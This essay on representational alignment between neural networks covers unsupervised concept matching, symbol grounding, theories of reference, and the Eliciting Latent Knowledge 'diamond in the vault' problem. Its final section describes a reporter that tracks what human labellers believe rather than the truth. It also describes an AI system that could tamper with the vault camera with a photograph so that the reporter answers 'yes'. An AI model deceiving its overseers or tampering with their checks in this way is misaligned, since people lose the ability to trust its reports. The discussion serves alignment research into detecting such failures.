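In 2002, Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky published ABSURDIST, an early algorithm for matching the concepts in two systems. It evaluates every possible match between a concept in one system and a concept in the other, and strengthens matches that are consistent with one another. If robin and sparrow are close in one system, matching them to two concepts that are close in the other strengthens both matches. Their simulations showed that the relations within each system could be enough to translate between the systems. They also found that a little outside information about which concepts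 correspond made those relations much more useful.

In the temperature example, knowing only that "hot" matches "hot" rules out the reversed order and settles the other three words. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) presents a family of methods based on such known matches. In one of them, researchers choose a set of anchor items that both networks have processed and describe every other item by its angle to each anchor. This makes two networks with incompatible coordinates directly comparable and lets researchers connect parts of them without further training.

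In 2020, Brett Roads and Bradley Love tested whether the correct pairing between two sets of concepts stands out without any pairs known in advance. They built one set of concept representations from text and others from which things appear together in images or audio, then scored possible pairings by how well the two tables of similarities agreed. The signal in favour of the correct pairing grew stronger as they added concepts. This makes sense because the number of distances grows faster than the information needed to identify a pairing. Ten concepts have 3.6 million possible pairings, so identifying one takes about 22 bits, or 0.48 bits from each of the 45 distances. A hundred concepts have about 10¹⁵⁸ pairings, but identifying one takes only about 0.11 bits from each of the 4,950 distances. The search becomes much harder, though, because there are too many pairings to check them all.

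*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* reviews several later attempts. Schnaus and colleagues matched vision models to language models on ten classes, few enough to check every pairing, and in the best case matched all ten correctly. The same approach labelled CIFAR-10 photographs with 51.1% accuracy without any labelled examples, against 10% for guessing. Aho and colleagues simulated a child who knows some words and has to match two new words to two new pictures. The simulated child was right about 80% of the time when it knew 21 concepts and about 90% when it knew 83, against 50% for guessing.

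Kawakita and colleagues applied unsupervised alignment to people's and language models' similarity judgements of 93 colours. They used Gromov–Wasserstein matching, which minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ,

where D and D′ are the two dissimilarity matrices and Tᵢₖ is the share of item i that the method assigns to item k. The sum covers every combination of two items from each system, so it is small when items that are close in one system go to items that are close in the other. GPT-4's colours aligned very well with those of people with typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's less well. In another study, Kawakita and colleagues could align two groups of people with typical colour vision, but not one of these groups with colour-blind participants.

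These results bear on Locke's question about whether two people experience the same colour differently. If twelve hues were evenly spaced around a circle, 24 ways of matching one person's hues to another's would preserve all the distances, because the circle can be rotated to twelve positions, with or without reflection. The success with 93 colours shows that human colour space is uneven enough to rule out such alternative matches. It doesn't show that red looks the same to everyone, since two people's experiences of red could differ and still have the same relations to their experiences of other colours.

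Jha and colleagues (2025) aligned text representations from different language models using vec2vec, a method that translates vectors from one model's space into another's without being given pairs of vectors for the same text. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator is trained to make that harder. Translating a vector there and back must also return roughly the original. The cosine similarity between a translated vector and the correct one reached 0.92 for the best pairs of models, and the translations retained enough information to recover parts of the original texts.

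Neither of vec2vec's two tests would detect the reversed temperature words, because the reversed words occupy the same set of positions as the real ones and reversing twice restores the original. The method succeeds because the meanings of real texts are arranged much less symmetrically. It also benefits from both systems having learned from human writing. The review also describes unsupervised matching between speech and text, which did worse than matching with known pairs. Early unsupervised methods for translating between languages often failed for dissimilar languages such as English and Finnish, although a later one succeeded.

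### Shared structure and symbol grounding

Unsupervised alignment is relevant to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. A dictionary defines each word with other words, so someone who knows none of them can follow the definitions forever without learning what any word refers to. Harnad argued that some symbols must be connected to the world through perception.

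Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning to language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. When one islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, they argue, the octopus can't understand the message because it has never come across coconuts or catapults.

"The Representational Alignment Hypothesis" suggests that shared structure could solve the problem. It follows Anders Søgaard's explanation that words occur together because the things they refer to occur together in people's experience, and extends this to photographs and recordings. An octopus with a camera could therefore build a space of images, align it with the space of words and work out which images go with "coconut", even if it had never seen a coconut.

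This is a plausible account of how a system could learn what words refer to, but it depends on the octopus having the camera. The images are already connected to things, and alignment lets the octopus use that connection to work out what the words refer to. If it aligned the islanders' English with another unknown language instead, it could translate well between the two without knowing what either was about. The review's account also depends on causes, because on that account structure grounds words only if the world has caused it in the right way.

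The review gives another reason to distinguish structure from reference. The word "dragon" has nearly the same neighbours in English as in Portuguese, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents and monsters. The structures match although there are no dragons to refer to. The review uses this example to argue against the claim that converging models reveal the fundamental structure of reality, but the example is an equally good reason not to treat a match as proof of reference.

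In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) interpret their own results more cautiously. They trained a simulated agent to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a small grid world. Its representations of words started out identical and changed only as it learned to imitate successful actions. Milano and Nolfi then used nearest-neighbour overlap to compare the agent's representations of all 108 possible instructions with those of language models and of models trained on images and text.

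The matches with three language models and with the image-and-text model BLIP were well above chance. The paper's text gives an overlap of 0.70 to 0.73 for 15 neighbours, but its detailed results give 0.66 to 0.70. Milano and Nolfi conclude that the systems share an organization but not an identical grounding, and warn that their measures do not test whether the representations serve the same function.

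Even the shared organization may be coarse. The 108 instructions combine six verb phrases, three objects and six colours, so each instruction has 17 others with the same verb phrase. Suppose two systems both grouped the instructions by verb phrase but ordered the neighbours within each group at random. They would share, on average, k/17 of their k nearest neighbours, which is close to or above the agreement that Milano and Nolfi found.

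| Neighbours compared (k) | Random vectors | Agent with BLIP and the three language models | Systems that share only the verb groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.88 |

Grouping by colour would give the same figures, since each colour also appears in 18 instructions. All the systems processed the same sentences, so shared words could have produced such groups without a shared understanding of actions. Comparing neighbours only among instructions with the same verb phrase, and then only among those with the same colour, would show whether the systems agree on anything finer than these groups.

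### What causes add to structure

If structure doesn't determine reference, something else must connect representations to the world. Causal theories hold that a representation is about whatever causes it in the right way. Fodor and Lepore used this idea against Churchland. They argued that if a dimension of the space means "red" because red things cause activity along it, then the representation of a dog could just as well mean "dog" because dogs cause it. Its position in the space would then be irrelevant to what it refers to.

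Hilary Putnam's 1975 thought experiment shows how, on such a view, representations with the same geometry can refer to different things. He imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could have the same patterns of brain activity as a person on Earth. Every measure of geometry would then give a perfect score, but the word "water" would refer to water for the person on Earth and to the local liquid for the other. Representations with different geometry can also refer to the same thing. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which other people could tell them apart.

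Causal theories have to separate the causes that determine a representation's content from those that don't. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this problem through the work of Fred Dretske and Fodor. A bat at dusk may activate a network's representation of a bird. If every cause counted, the representation would mean "bird or bat at dusk", and the network would not have made a mistake. For Dretske, the representation means "bird" if its function is to indicate birds. For Fodor, it means "bird" if bats activate it only because birds do, while birds would activate it even if bats did not.

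Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied a related theory to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). A person who knows almost nothing about a long-dead mathematician can still refer to him by name, because the name has passed through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text a language model learns from belongs to such chains, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer too. A critic can reply that a chain continues only if each speaker intends to use the name as earlier speakers did, and it's disputed whether language models have such intentions.

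If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's word "bird" can refer to birds even when the model's similarity judgements differ from a person's. But their argument concerns the words a model produces, and researchers who study activations want to know about the internal representations that determine those words. A model's word "diamond" could refer to diamonds while the internal signal that makes it say "the diamond is safe" responds to something else.

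### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe such a case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system may have information about the vault that people watching the video lack. To extract it, researchers train a "reporter", which answers questions such as "is the diamond there?" from the system's activations. People who watch the video provide the training labels.

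A reporter could fit these labels either by reporting whether the diamond is there or by reporting what a person watching the video would believe, which in simple scenes depends on whether the camera shows a diamond.

| Scene | Diamond is there | Camera shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief has visibly taken it | No | No |
| A thief has taken it and put a photograph in front of the camera | No | Yes |
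| Someone has covered the lens | Yes | No |

Suppose one system represents only whether the diamond is there and another represents only whether the camera shows it. In ordinary scenes like the first two, the distances between scenes are identical in both systems, so RSA and CKA give perfect scores. A probe for either property detects the other equally well. The systems make the same choices in every triplet and can be stitched together without loss.

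As with birds and flight, a few exceptions barely lower the score. When a set of 100 scenes includes one scene with each kind of tampering, the distances still correlate at 0.92, and a researcher might well attribute the difference to noise.

The most direct test uses scenes chosen to separate the two properties. The first, third and fourth scenes in the table form a suitable triplet. A system that represents the diamond's location picks the photograph as the odd one out, because that is the only scene without a diamond, while a system that represents the camera image picks the covered lens. Researchers can run this test for any kind of tampering they can stage and verify, for example by opening the vault afterwards.

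Better labels do not entirely solve the problem. If the people who provide the labels also have a scale that weighs the diamond, a photograph will no longer fool them, but a piece of glass of the right weight still might. A reporter that predicts what they believe would fit the improved labels as well as one that reports the truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered further ways to favour the truthful reporter, such as penalising reporters that are complex or need a lot of computation. For each one, they could imagine a case in which it failed.

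Researchers can also give the system new information without changing the camera image, such as a report that a thief has put a photograph in front of the camera, or a recording of someone opening the vault. A representation of the diamond's location should then change, while a representation of the image should stay the same. This still does not rule out a reporter that predicts people's beliefs, because people who heard the recording would change their minds too. The new information should therefore go only to the system, while the people who provide the labels still see an untouched diamond.

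Intervening on the activations provides a different kind of evidence. Researchers could shift the candidate direction for "the diamond is there" and ask the system to predict both what the camera will show and what a jeweller would find on opening the vault. If the direction stands for the diamond itself, the jeweller's predicted findings should change even when a photograph keeps the camera image the same. If only the predicted image changes, the direction stands for the image.

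Researchers could run these tests on many kinds of tampering in simulated vaults, because a simulation records where the diamond is regardless of what the camera shows. They could train a reporter on some kinds of tampering and test it on others. Success would be evidence that the reporter also works for tampering that people can't detect, but researchers could not check this directly in a real vault.

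The difference matters because people want the diamond rather than a picture of it. Fodor and Lepore made a similar point about imitation diamonds. Manufacturers make these as similar to diamonds as they can, but wanting a diamond does not mean wanting an imitation. Two things are similar in particular respects, and a person's goal may depend on a respect in which they differ. A system trained to keep the reporter's answer at "yes" could put up the photograph itself, and the reporter that tracks the camera would still answer "yes".
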